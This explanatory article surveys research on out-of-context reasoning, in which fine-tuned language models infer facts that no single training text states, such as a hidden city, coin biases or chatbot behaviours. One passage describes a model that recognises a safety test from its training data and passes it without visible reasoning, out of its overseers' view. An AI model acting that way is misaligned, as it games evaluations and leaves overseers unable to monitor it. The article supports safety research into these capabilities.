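# Facts that fine-tuned language models infer from scattered training data

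## What it means for a model to know a fact that no training text states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on thousands of short texts, each giving the distance or compass direction between a well-known city and a place called only "City 50337". No text named the place, but together the texts fit only one large city, Paris. When the researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, with none of these texts in the prompt, it could often name Paris. It could also pick out the city's country and a typical food.

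The identity of City 50337 is a latent fact, meaning that the training examples jointly imply it but no single example states it. One distance, say 16,900 km from Sydney, leaves a circle of possible places on the globe. A distance from a second city leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a third normally identifies the city. The researchers also added noise to the distances, which blurs the circles, so more distances are needed to identify the city. "City 50337" is a code name that meant nothing to the model beforehand, so a correct answer about it has to come from the new texts or from a lucky guess.

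*Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as "internalizing" a text when it treats the content as true in answering related questions. For example, a model that has internalized the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will suggest going to Rome when someone asks how to reach the tower from London. In this sense, a model knows a fact when it can use it to answer questions unlike the training text. A model that can only recite the distance from City 50337 to Sydney has memorised a document but does not yet know where the city is.

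### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Between input and output, it works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) gives the sizes for one version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,257 and becomes a vector of 1,600 numbers. Forty-eight layers add to that vector in turn, and a final multiplication converts the result into 50,257 scores, or logits, one for each possible next token.

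An activation is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer. The model's weights are the numbers inside the layers that determine what each layer adds to that vector. The weights stay the same across prompts, but the model computes new activations for each text.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning then changes those weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When the distance texts are not in the prompt, anything the model retains from them is stored in its weights and can affect an answer only through the activations those weights produce.

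Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Many experiments on latent facts use a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, A is a matrix with r rows, B is a matrix with r columns, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. At rank 64, A and B together have about 524,000 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in a square W with 4,096 rows.

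With LoRA's new matrix, an input vector x produces the output Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). A reduces x to r numbers, and B uses those numbers to combine r fixed directions. Whatever this part of the network learns in fine-tuning therefore reaches the rest as an added vector built from those r directions. Researchers can isolate that vector by running the same text with and without the LoRA addition. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) does this with rank 64 and α = 32.

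Findings about LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what its matrices could hold. This is reassuring for experiments of modest size, though the two methods could perform equally well and still change the model differently inside.

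One of the simplest ways to look inside a model is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in the same post. It applies the network's final multiplication to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens that score highest. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave plausible guesses, and the last ones refined them. But the lens can miss information that the network is carrying. When a passage repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word rose to the top only in the very last layers. Earlier layers had evidently carried the information in a form that the lens did not show as the word itself. An activation could hold an inferred fact in such a form too.

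### Out-of-context reasoning and where the term comes from

A model's context is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. In-context learning draws on examples in that text while the model is answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with fine-tuning because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An example would be pasting two hundred distances into a prompt and then asking for the city.

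A model can also reach an answer by first writing out reasoning steps, which is called chain of thought. In the notation of *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), a model given a question q produces some reasoning r and then an answer a that depends on both q and r. In chain of thought, r consists of ordinary tokens that anyone can read, but when a model answers without it, any intermediate reasoning stays in the network's internal vectors.

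In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion from its training data even though neither that data nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the written answer.

The phrase "out-of-context" goes back to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who used it in a workshop paper, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, and then in their longer 2023 study. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of document. Some were definitions like "Define xyz Cleopatra", with another random string in place of the word "Define". Others were questions and answers about xyz, such as when xyz was born. Definitions and questions were always in separate documents, but the model still answered new questions about a string better when the training data had included a correct definition of it.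 The researchers called this out-of-context learning to stress that separation and to avoid confusion with in-context learning.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, borrowed the term "out-of-context" from earlier work and applied it to reasoning. By their definition, a model performs "sophisticated out-of-context reasoning" when a training document influences its output on a prompt and only a sophisticated understanding of both texts would reveal how they are connected. They did not define "sophisticated" rigorously, and they granted that nearly everything a language model does relies to some degree on information outside the prompt, so the category has no sharp boundary. They were interested in safety testing, because a model that had read about a test during training might later recognise the test and work out how to pass it. If it did this without a chain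 of thought, its overseers would have no written steps to monitor.

Treutlein and colleagues narrowed Berglund's definition, which the influence of a single document can satisfy. In their inductive out-of-context reasoning, the training set holds many indirect observations of one latent value. No single observation is enough to infer the value, so the model has to combine many of them and then use the value on different tasks.

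Owain Evans, a co-author of both papers, later gave the broadest definition in a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). The primer applies the term whenever a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning is absent from the context window. Immediately answering 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) therefore counts, even though the prompt contains every number needed. The primer acknowledges that other definitions exist. For latent facts, the relevant definition is the narrower one, which also requires the evidence to be missing from the prompt.

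Another definition does not require the reasoning to be sound. *Generalization or Hallucination?* describes an ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, even those with no causal link, and argues that the same mechanism produces both correct generalisation from new facts and false statements. A conclusion that a model reaches out of context may therefore be wrong, so experimenters need to use a hidden value they already know.

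### The formal set-up

Treutlein and colleagues choose two functions of a hidden value z so that a model can do well on the test questions only if it has learned z. The first function, φₜ, generates training documents d₁, …, dₙ from z, and the second, φₑ, generates the test questions from z. When z is the city of Paris, φₜ produces statements about distance and direction, and φₑ produces questions about the country, the city's name and the local food. The questions differ in form from the training documents and draw on knowledge from pretraining, and no training document appears in the prompt.

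Probability theory gives a yardstick for how much the documents support each candidate. If the documents are independent of one another once z is fixed, then

p(z | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ p(z) · p(d₁ | z) · … · p(dₙ | z)

so each document multiplies the plausibility of a candidate by how well that candidate predicts it. Nothing in the set-up assumes that a network carries out this calculation. The formula does show why weak evidence can add up. In a version with biased coins, each training document records a single flip, which says almost nothing about whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues work out that telling the two apart at 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

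A model might still score well without having learned z. In the task with 19 hidden arithmetic functions, each under its own code name, a model might answer "x + 14" whichever function the question concerned, and sometimes be right. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct definition under the correct code name with its average probability under randomly chosen other names. A model that always gave one of the 19 definitions, without having learned which belonged to which name, would be right 1 time in 19 on average. Only a score above that baseline shows that the model has linked a value to its label.

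### Three cases

In the City 50337 experiment, the model infers a value from observations. Training favours this inference because a model that has placed the city in northern France will predict the next distance better. Training does not force the inference, though, because a model could also lower its error by memorising each distance.

Acting on a description without examples is a different problem. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements about fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The data contained no German reply from Pangolin. The researchers then prompted the model in English to respond as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German. The training data state the fact outright, so it is not latent. The model has to go from the statement to the behaviour, and learning to predict the sentence about Pangolin does not obviously require that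 step.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of chatbots, then showed them sample replies and asked them to name the chatbot and describe how it behaves. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, and in this design the explanation is in the training data while the observations are in the prompt. In a second experiment they moved the sample replies into training too, so the prompt contained neither the descriptions nor the replies.

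The remaining case is joining two facts that the model learned separately. Evans's example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, with an instruction to answer immediately. To work out the answer, Camilo José Cela, a model needs her birth year, 1989, and the 1989 laureate. This is a two-hop question, and 1989 is its bridge entity, the unstated middle item that links the two facts. Training data may state both facts but never together. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorised the answer, so many prefer synthetic facts, which are invented so that no model could have been trained on them before.

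Experiments often mix these cases. In one version of the chatbot test, the prompt mentioned only Latent AI, a fictitious company. To reply in German, the model had to connect the company with Pangolin and then act on Pangolin's description. Berglund and colleagues found that this was much harder for the model.

### Two senses of "combined"

Researchers who say that a model "combined" what it learned can mean two things. The first is that the model pooled evidence across documents during training. Many small weight changes, each from a few distances, leave the network with one value for City 50337. The second is that the model joined facts it had already stored, presumably when a question arrived. For example, to answer a question about the food in City 50337, the model has to connect the city, France and French cooking. That answer depends on both processes.

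A correct answer does not show when the model combined the facts behind it. In a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans described two possible mechanisms for a chain of premises learned from separate documents. The model might retrieve the premises one after another in its forward pass, the single run through the layers that yields the next token. Or it might have already derived the conclusion during training and retrieve only that. Success on a chain of two premises is consistent with either mechanism. Evans thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve a hundred premises in sequence when asked, so success on a chain that long would suggest that the model had combined them during training.

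There is some evidence about when a model pools observations. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents directly into GPT-3.5's prompt, allowed no chain of thought, and got worse results than from fine-tuning. They argue that if the model could not work out the value from documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling memorised documents while answering, and more likely learned the value during fine-tuning. The argument is indirect, and the fine-tuned models had seen about 5,000 documents per city, far more than any prompt held. However, increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement.

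### When a direct question is enough

A model can often state a latent fact when asked, even though the reasoning that led to it appears nowhere in writing. Treutlein and colleagues include what they call reflection questions, which ask for z directly. GPT-3.5 gave the right city 56% of the time on average, with no training on questions of that form.

Whether a model seems to know a fact depends much on the question. When Imran and colleagues asked models to identify themselves from sample replies, GPT-4o reliably inferred only Pangolin's name, while the models were better at describing the behaviour they had just seen. A direct question also requires knowing what to ask about. Only someone who has seen the code name can ask "What is City 50337?", and in one of Treutlein's tasks, where the hidden value is a pair of functions, the training data contain no code name.

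## Inferring a hidden value from scattered observations

Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that removing dangerous information from training data might not stop a model from learning it. A developer could delete every passage that states how to make a pathogen, but other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, may still contain hints. The researchers used harmless hidden values to test whether a model could put such hints together. In each of five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on one narrow kind of document and then asked it different kinds of questions, which it had to answer without chain of thought.

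| Task | Hidden value | Content of one document | Documents per run | Runs (GPT-3.5 / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The real cities behind five code names | A rough distance or a compass direction | 25,225 | 10 / 5 |
| Functions | 19 arithmetic functions, each under a random name | Usually one input and its output | 96,000 | 10 / 0 |
| Mixture of functions | A pair of functions with no name | Three inputs and outputs from one of the pair | 6,000 | 20 / 10 |
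| Coins | The biases of four coins | One flip | 6,000 | 24 / 8 |
| Parity | Eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even | 32,000 | 10 / 5 |

### Locating a city from distances

Paris is about 16,960 km from Sydney. All the points at that distance from Sydney form a circle on the globe, and London is only about 30 km farther from Sydney than Paris is, so this distance alone cannot distinguish the two cities. Santiago in Chile is about 11,650 km from Paris. The circle of points at that distance from Santiago crosses the Sydney circle at Paris and at one other place, in the Atlantic west of Scotland. A third distance, to Kinshasa, rules out the Atlantic point, because Kinshasa is about 6,050 km from Paris and about 7,300 km from that point.

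The distances in the training documents were less exact than this. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km in either direction and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so one document gave the distance to Santiago as 11,800 km. These errors turn each circle into a band at least 400 km wide. The Sydney and Santiago bands run almost parallel near Paris, and their overlap also includes London. The distance from Kinshasa helps, because London is over 300 km farther from Kinshasa than Paris is, but one unlucky error could still point to the wrong city. With hundreds of reference cities in different directions, the errors largely cancel.

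Each run had five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers compared each with 500 known cities, asking for distance and direction and phrasing every question in five ways, which made 5,000 documents per hidden city. Another 45 per city compared the hidden cities with each other. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, because a distance of 20 km from Versailles, for example, would identify Paris with almost no inference. Every prompt opened with a note that a GPS company gives ID numbers to cities around the world and that the assistant has access to their real names. The note made clear that "City 50337" stood for a real city, but not which one.

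After one pass through the data, GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new, distant cities with an average error of 283 km and got every compass direction right. It did worse on cities closer than 2,000 km, probably because it had never been trained to give such short distances.

The researchers then asked what the code names stood for. Excluding refusals, the models named the right city in 56% of answers on average. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to control the alternatives. For Paris, the wrong answers were Amsterdam, Luxembourg, Berlin and London in one question, and Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon and Nice in another. The models chose the correct city more often than untrained models did in both kinds of question. To answer the food question, the models also had to connect the city to its country's cooking. Given options such as boeuf bourguignon, beef Wellington and the German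 Butterkuchen, they assigned the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options.

These cities were easy to guess, though. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The researchers attributed these problems to a strong bias from pretraining towards famous cities, so they chose large, famous cities for the test. The 56% therefore comes from cities that the model's bias already favoured. A model that had inferred only that the city was in France could still answer Paris by choosing the best-known city there. The question with London and Berlin among the options is better evidence that the model inferred the city's location, since all the options are famous capitals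 except perhaps Luxembourg.

### Ruling out a lucky guess

A fine-tuned model may also answer "Paris" for every code name because the city is famous. It would then be right about City 50337 without having learned anything about it. Treutlein and colleagues' comparison with other code names detects this, because such a model gives "Paris" the same probability under every name.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original one would be misleading for open questions. The original model was not trained on the name "City 50337" and mostly refuses to answer, so it scores close to zero, and a fine-tuned model that merely guessed could appear to have improved.

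Shuffling the names does not show how precise the model's knowledge is, and the researchers had to change the baseline from task to task. For multiple-choice questions about cities, they used the model before fine-tuning, which picks a letter even when it has no information about the answer. For questions about whether a coin is biased, they used the probability that the fine-tuned model assigned to "biased" when the coin was fair. They acknowledge that averaging across all the questions in a task gives a crude measure.

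### Functions from single inputs and outputs

A document in the functions task might show that a function with a random six-letter name returns 6 for the input 19. That fits both division by 3, rounded down, and x − 13. If another document shows that the same function returns 10 for the input 30, that rules out x − 13. No document gave a function's definition, and each simple document was a short Python program showing a single input and output.

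On average, half the documents were of this simple kind, which gave the model about 13 examples of each input for each of the 19 functions. The other documents combined functions, for example by feeding the output of one into another, but used only eight of the 19, so the researchers could test whether the model could combine the remaining 11, which it had seen only one at a time. This was the only task whose training data included examples in the same form as a test question. The researchers added them because the question was too hard without them.

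GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions in Python, but it struggled with those that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. Results also differed widely between some similar functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often giving x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not specify which. The researchers could not explain the difference between the two functions' results, and they warn that results for single functions are noisy. Some random function names beginning with "py" also led the model to reply with the text that Python prints for a function object instead of a definition.

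GPT-3.5 could also run functions backwards. Given an output of −76, it could suggest −75 as the input when the function was x − 1. This is surprising because earlier work had found that models trained on a relation in one direction often cannot use it in the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the function's name to a function it could already invert, so it did not need to memorise the reversed pairs. The model was worse at combining functions. With functions it had seen only individually, it scored 6 percentage points above the baseline on questions that fed one function's output into another, and 20 points above it on questions that added or subtracted two outputs.

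To test whether the model could produce x + 14 only because that function was common in its pretraining data, the researchers trained models on addition and subtraction with constants of up to 1,000, most of which rarely appear in definitions. The models could still define and invert functions such as x + 883. This suggests that a definition does not have to be common for a model to infer it, though addition itself is a very familiar operation.

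### A hidden pair with no name

In the tasks with code names, a model could store what it learns under the name. The presence of a name like "City 50337" is also a hint that there is something to learn about. The mixture task has no such name. For each run, the researchers picked two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x mod 2 (the remainder after dividing by 2), and x/2 rounded down. Each document applied one of the two, chosen at random, to three inputs in a row. Nothing in the document indicated which function it used or that only two were possible.

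If the pair is x − 1 and 3x and the first input is 76, the output is equally likely to be 75 or 228, so the best prediction gives each number half the probability. The first output usually shows which function applies, and the model can then predict the next two correctly. GPT-3.5 learned to do both almost perfectly.

The models were much worse at describing what they had learned. They scored poorly, though above the baseline, when shown the five functions and asked for every one that could have produced the outputs. An answer counted as correct only if it included both functions and no others. The models also answered that there were two functions more often than the untrained model did, and they could give the largest or smallest possible output for an input.

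The gap between prediction and description is wider in the mixture task than in any other. A name may therefore help a model report a latent fact, although the mixture task is also harder because its answer is a set. Before each question, the researchers included a prompt in the training format with its outputs blanked out, because this improved the answers. The familiar format may have substituted for a name.

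### Coins, where each document carries almost no evidence

A single coin flip is much less informative than a distance, even one with an error of 200 km. Suppose a coin has either a 0.7 or a 0.8 chance of landing heads, and both are initially equally likely. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and a tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The probability that this is the 0.7 coin therefore falls from 50% to about 47% after one head, or rises to 60% after one tail.

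If the coin really is the 0.7 one, the average evidence from a flip is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ −0.093 + 0.122 ≈ 0.028 nats,

where a nat is the unit of evidence measured in natural logarithms. Being 90% sure means having odds of 9 to 1, or about 2.2 nats, and the coin provides that much after 78 flips on average. But some runs of 78 flips contain too many heads and point to the wrong coin. Treutlein and colleagues' figure of 122 flips for 90% confidence allows for such runs, and by the same calculation 95% confidence takes 200.

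Each training run had four coins, two of them fair, one biased towards heads and one biased equally towards tails. The model saw 1,500 flips of each coin, and saw each flip four times. The biased coins had a bias of 0.7 for half the models and 0.8 for the other half. Some training documents gave the result of a flip as "H" or "T", while others showed it indirectly, through a small program that printed "success" when a bet on the flip won.

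When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, including those trained on a 0.7 coin, so the most likely answer didn't show which coin a model had seen. But the preference was stronger in the models trained on a 0.8 coin. By comparing its strength, the researchers could identify the right coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all eight GPT-4 runs.

Part of the error was already present in the models' predictions of the flips. When 70% of a coin's flips are heads, the best prediction gives heads a probability of 0.7. These models overshot, giving about 0.82 for the 0.7 coin and 0.97 for the 0.8 coin. A model that has learned 0.82 describes its own predictions accurately when it answers "0.8". To test whether the models were reporting their learned values, the researchers rescored the answers against those values. When the models had to write out the probability themselves,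 the new scoring improved GPT-4's results and worsened GPT-3.5's, so the test was inconclusive. The researchers also do not know why the models overshot. They suggest that OpenAI's earlier training of the models on human feedback may have made their predictions too extreme, or that its fine-tuning service does something undisclosed.

The models did better on simpler questions. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline when asked whether heads was more likely than tails and when deciding how much to bet on heads, but it could not tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did well on both kinds of question.

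### Parity, where evidence has to fit together

With coins and cities, every document pushes the estimate a little in some direction. Parity is different because an observation may reveal nothing about any one variable until another observation joins it. Suppose that X1, X2 and X3 are each 0 or 1, and that the training data give three sums modulo 2, meaning that an even sum counts as 0 and an odd sum as 1:

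X1 + X2 = 1

X2 + X3 = 0

X1 + X2 + X3 = 1

X1 + X2 = 1 shows that exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1, but not which. X2 + X3 = 0 shows only that X2 and X3 are equal. In X1 + X2 + X3 = 1, each variable could still be either 0 or 1. Together, the three equations have only one solution. Since X1 + X2 is 1 and adding X3 still gives 1, X3 must be 0. X2 equals X3, so it is also 0, and X1 must be 1.

A computer can do this for any number of variables by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations until one unknown is left. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) describes it as an efficient solution to the standard form of the problem. But elimination works on equations that are all available to the program at once. Fine-tuning makes a small change to the model's weights after each batch of documents, and the model is not instructed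 to keep the equations or solve them.

Treutlein and colleagues gave random five-letter names to eight variables, four with the value 1 and four with the value 0. Each document gave the parity of the sum of four, five or six of them. Sums of four or six variables cannot determine the values, because swapping all the 0s and 1s does not change the parity of a sum with an even number of terms. The model could learn which group had the value 1 only from the documents with five variables.

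The design was slightly less strict than the worked example, because the same variable could occur more than once in a sum. Two copies cancel, so A + B + B + C + C has the same parity as A alone. If sums of four, five and six terms were equally common, about 6% of documents would reduce to a single variable. A model that had learned to cancel repeated terms could work out some values from single documents, without combining equations. Success still requires the model to use values learned from sums to answer quite different questions, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve a system of equations spread over many documents.

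GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in short programs it had not seen in training. One program printed one of two English words depending on whether a variable was 1, and another divided the variable by 3. For some of these questions, the researchers first had to show the model a few solved examples with other variables, because training on so many answers of 0 or 1 had made the models prone to giving 0 or 1 whatever the question.

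### Fine-tuning compared with a prompt full of examples

When Treutlein and colleagues put training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model did worse on all five tasks. In-context learning essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, but beat its baseline on the two function tasks. It did better than fine-tuning on a few questions, such as those that required feeding one function's output into another.

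The 200 documents in the longest prompts should have been enough, although fine-tuning used far more data, with up to 32,000 documents relevant to a single question in the parity task. A few distances are enough to locate a city, and 200 flips can distinguish a coin with bias 0.7 from one with bias 0.8 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 could not use this evidence in its prompt, at least without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions through thousands of small corrections, whereas the prompted model had to work out the answer as it read.

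This does not make fine-tuning the better way to learn in general, as the researchers explicitly say. They chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do and did not try to improve the prompts. They also did not test chain of thought, although a model that could write out its working would be much better able to solve a set of parity equations. The gap also depended on the model. In early trials, GPT-4 learned from the prompt better than GPT-3.5 in every task. GPT-4o also did better than GPT-3.5 in the city task, though still worse than the fine-tuned models.

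A later comparison favored in-context learning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description, while others appeared in both orders. The model was then given descriptions of celebrities from the first group and asked for their names. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, when it favored names that had been prediction targets in training. In-context learning also did better at drawing conclusions from pairs of premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

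The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the celebrity data, one sentence contains the whole fact and the model only has to reverse it. In the city task, the model has to combine many rough numbers, but the answer is a place it knows well from pretraining. Fine-tuning may be good at attaching a new name to an old concept but poor at making a new fact usable in every direction. Lampinen and colleagues found some evidence that surrounding knowledge matters. When their invented facts formed a larger, consistent structure, fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversed questions. Results also improved when they had a model draw conclusions from the documents in its prompt and added these to the fine-tuning data, although the conclusions are then no longer latent because the training data contain them explicitly.

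*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also taught most models the rules of an artificial language better than in-context learning did, when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings. The prompts held only 32 examples so that they would fit in every model's context window.

Researchers have studied coin flips in the prompt more since 2024, and newer models handle them better than GPT-3.5 did. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed open models such as Llama 3.1 8B a sequence of flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next one. All the models initially favoured heads. As few as three flips brought their predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, but the predictions still did not match it after 100 flips.

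Gupta and colleagues described how the models updated by keeping running counts of heads and tails and multiplying both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which every flip counts equally. A γ slightly below 1 fitted the models' predictions better, as if older flips gradually counted for less. This fading would make it much harder to tell 0.7 from 0.8. If γ were 0.95, for example, even a very long sequence would give an estimate only about as precise as 39 equally weighted flips, and that distinction requires 122. Fine-tuning does not have to lose early observations, since examples can be repeated during training and their effects build up in the weights.

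In *Enough Coin Flips*, larger models were no better at learning the bias from examples. *BayesBench* (2026) gave newer models 100 flips one at a time. As models grew, their estimates for coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 separated more clearly, but the larger models often became overconfident, pushing their predictions towards 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian who began with no preference would put the chance of another head at 76/102, or about 75%. The fine-tuned GPT models in the coins task overshot in the same direction. It is unknown whether the cause is the same, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service cannot explain the overshoot in *BayesBench*, because those models had the flips in their prompts.

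### Larger and newer models

Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4 on four of the five tasks, leaving out functions because it would have cost too much. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on average in all four, even though the researchers had chosen the training settings using only GPT-3.5. In the city task, some of the improvement may have come from learning the training documents better, since the error in predicted distances fell from about 280 km to about 180 km. In the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at predicting new documents like those in training, but it was better at answering the different questions that depend on the latent fact. A model's error on held-out documents is therefore a poor guide to how much it can infer from its training data.

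Two models are not enough to establish a trend with size, and OpenAI did not disclose how it built them or whether its service fine-tuned both in the same way. The researchers tested open models only on the parity task, using LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Both beat the baseline after training on 384,000 examples instead of 32,000. The smaller model did better when asked directly for a variable's value, while the larger one did better at using the value to choose between two words or fill in text. On this evidence, size may help a model use a latent fact without helping it state one.

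All these models are now old. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from June 2023 to January 2024, and several generations have followed them. The 56% for naming a city describes GPT-3.5 under one set of prompts and should not be used as an estimate for current models. The 2024 paper argued that models were unlikely to show the ability in situations that matter for safety, because the tasks were simple and the results varied with the prompt. It added that real training data would be harder to learn from because the relevant documents would be scattered among many irrelevant ones, but perhaps easier because they would be more varied than 25,000 near-identical questions about distance.

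Little follow-up work has used the five tasks themselves. The reading list in Evans's 2026 primer has four works on this kind of inference, including *Connecting the Dots* itself, and only one of the other three reruns any of its tasks. In that work, Wang and colleagues tried cities and functions on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning every layer with LoRA produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, while fine-tuning a single layer worked well for a function and to some extent for a city. None of the four works runs all five tasks on a family of models that differ only in size, which would show whether the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was the start of a trend.

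## Acting on a description without having seen an example

In the city, coin and function tasks, the training data consisted of observations, and the model inferred the fact that explained them. A year earlier, Berglund and colleagues had fine-tuned models on text that described how fictitious chatbots behave but gave no examples, then tested whether the models could produce the behaviour themselves. Other researchers have since reused these chatbots and the method of preparing the data.

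### The chatbot experiments

The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with one simple behaviour. One of them, Pangolin, speaks German. In the harder version of the test, the researchers asked the model how Latent AI's assistant would answer a question such as "What's the weather like today?" The model had to link the company to Pangolin to give a German answer such as "Es ist sonnig".

An easier version put the chatbot's name in the prompt, so the model needed only the description. The researchers asked 100 questions for each chatbot and averaged the accuracy over all seven. Before fine-tuning, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 2%.

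The researchers first fine-tuned this model on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times. It scored at most 6%, and they attributed the small improvement to noise in the automatic grading of one task. One pass through the data gave a better score than five passes.

The researchers then replaced the copies of each chatbot's description with 300 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the behaviour. Accuracy rose to 17%. It reached 37% when the training data also included descriptions of three extra chatbots and 50 sample replies from each. The model could learn from these samples that a chatbot's description predicts its replies, but it still saw no replies from the seven chatbots in the test. Without paraphrases, the samples did not raise accuracy above the baseline.

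The average hides large differences between the chatbots. These are the results with both paraphrases and sample replies, including those for LLaMA, an early family of open models from Meta:

| Chatbot | Behaviour | GPT-3 175B | GPT-3 6.7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 40% | 31% |
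| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quokka was the easiest because its reply is a fixed phrase that a model can memorise. A model that had learned only this phrase would average 14%, so the 17% average from paraphrases alone could come largely from Quokka. Narwhal's task has two possible answers, so a score of 10% is far below chance and suggests that the model usually did not attempt the task. On Pangolin's task, only the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered in German at a measurable rate (9%).

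Overall accuracy rose with model size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 to 37% for the largest. The smallest model's score came almost entirely from Quokka, while the larger ones could also give antonyms and calling codes. Part of the improvement came from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, since small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

Accuracy fell only modestly when the researchers mixed ordinary web text in with the descriptions, even when web text made up 80% of the training data. This setup is still far from pretraining, where any one description would be a tiny fraction of the text.

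### Why paraphrases may help

Berglund and colleagues did not test why paraphrases help. One plausible reason is that a model can predict 300 identical sentences by memorising the exact string, which is of little use when a question begins differently. If the 300 sentences are worded differently, memorising one string is not enough, but learning the link between Pangolin and German helps predict all of them. With the size of the dataset fixed, accuracy was clearly above the baseline even when only a tenth of the documents were paraphrases.

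Word order may also matter, because fine-tuned models are bad at reversing what they have learned. A description such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" trains a model to predict the name from the behaviour, but in the test it must predict the behaviour from the name. A varied set of descriptions is likely to contain both orders.

In a later version of their study of aliases, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tried all six orders of the tag, the alias and the famous person's name. They found that models did very poorly at naming the person behind an alias when the alias came after the name. But order cannot fully explain the chatbot results, because repeating sentences like "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions" failed even though the name comes first.

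Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, fine-tuned models on computer programs and found that it was essential to vary the request that introduced each program. They used 20 templates for the request and left the program itself unchanged. A model may have to see the same information after many different cues before it can use that information after a new one.

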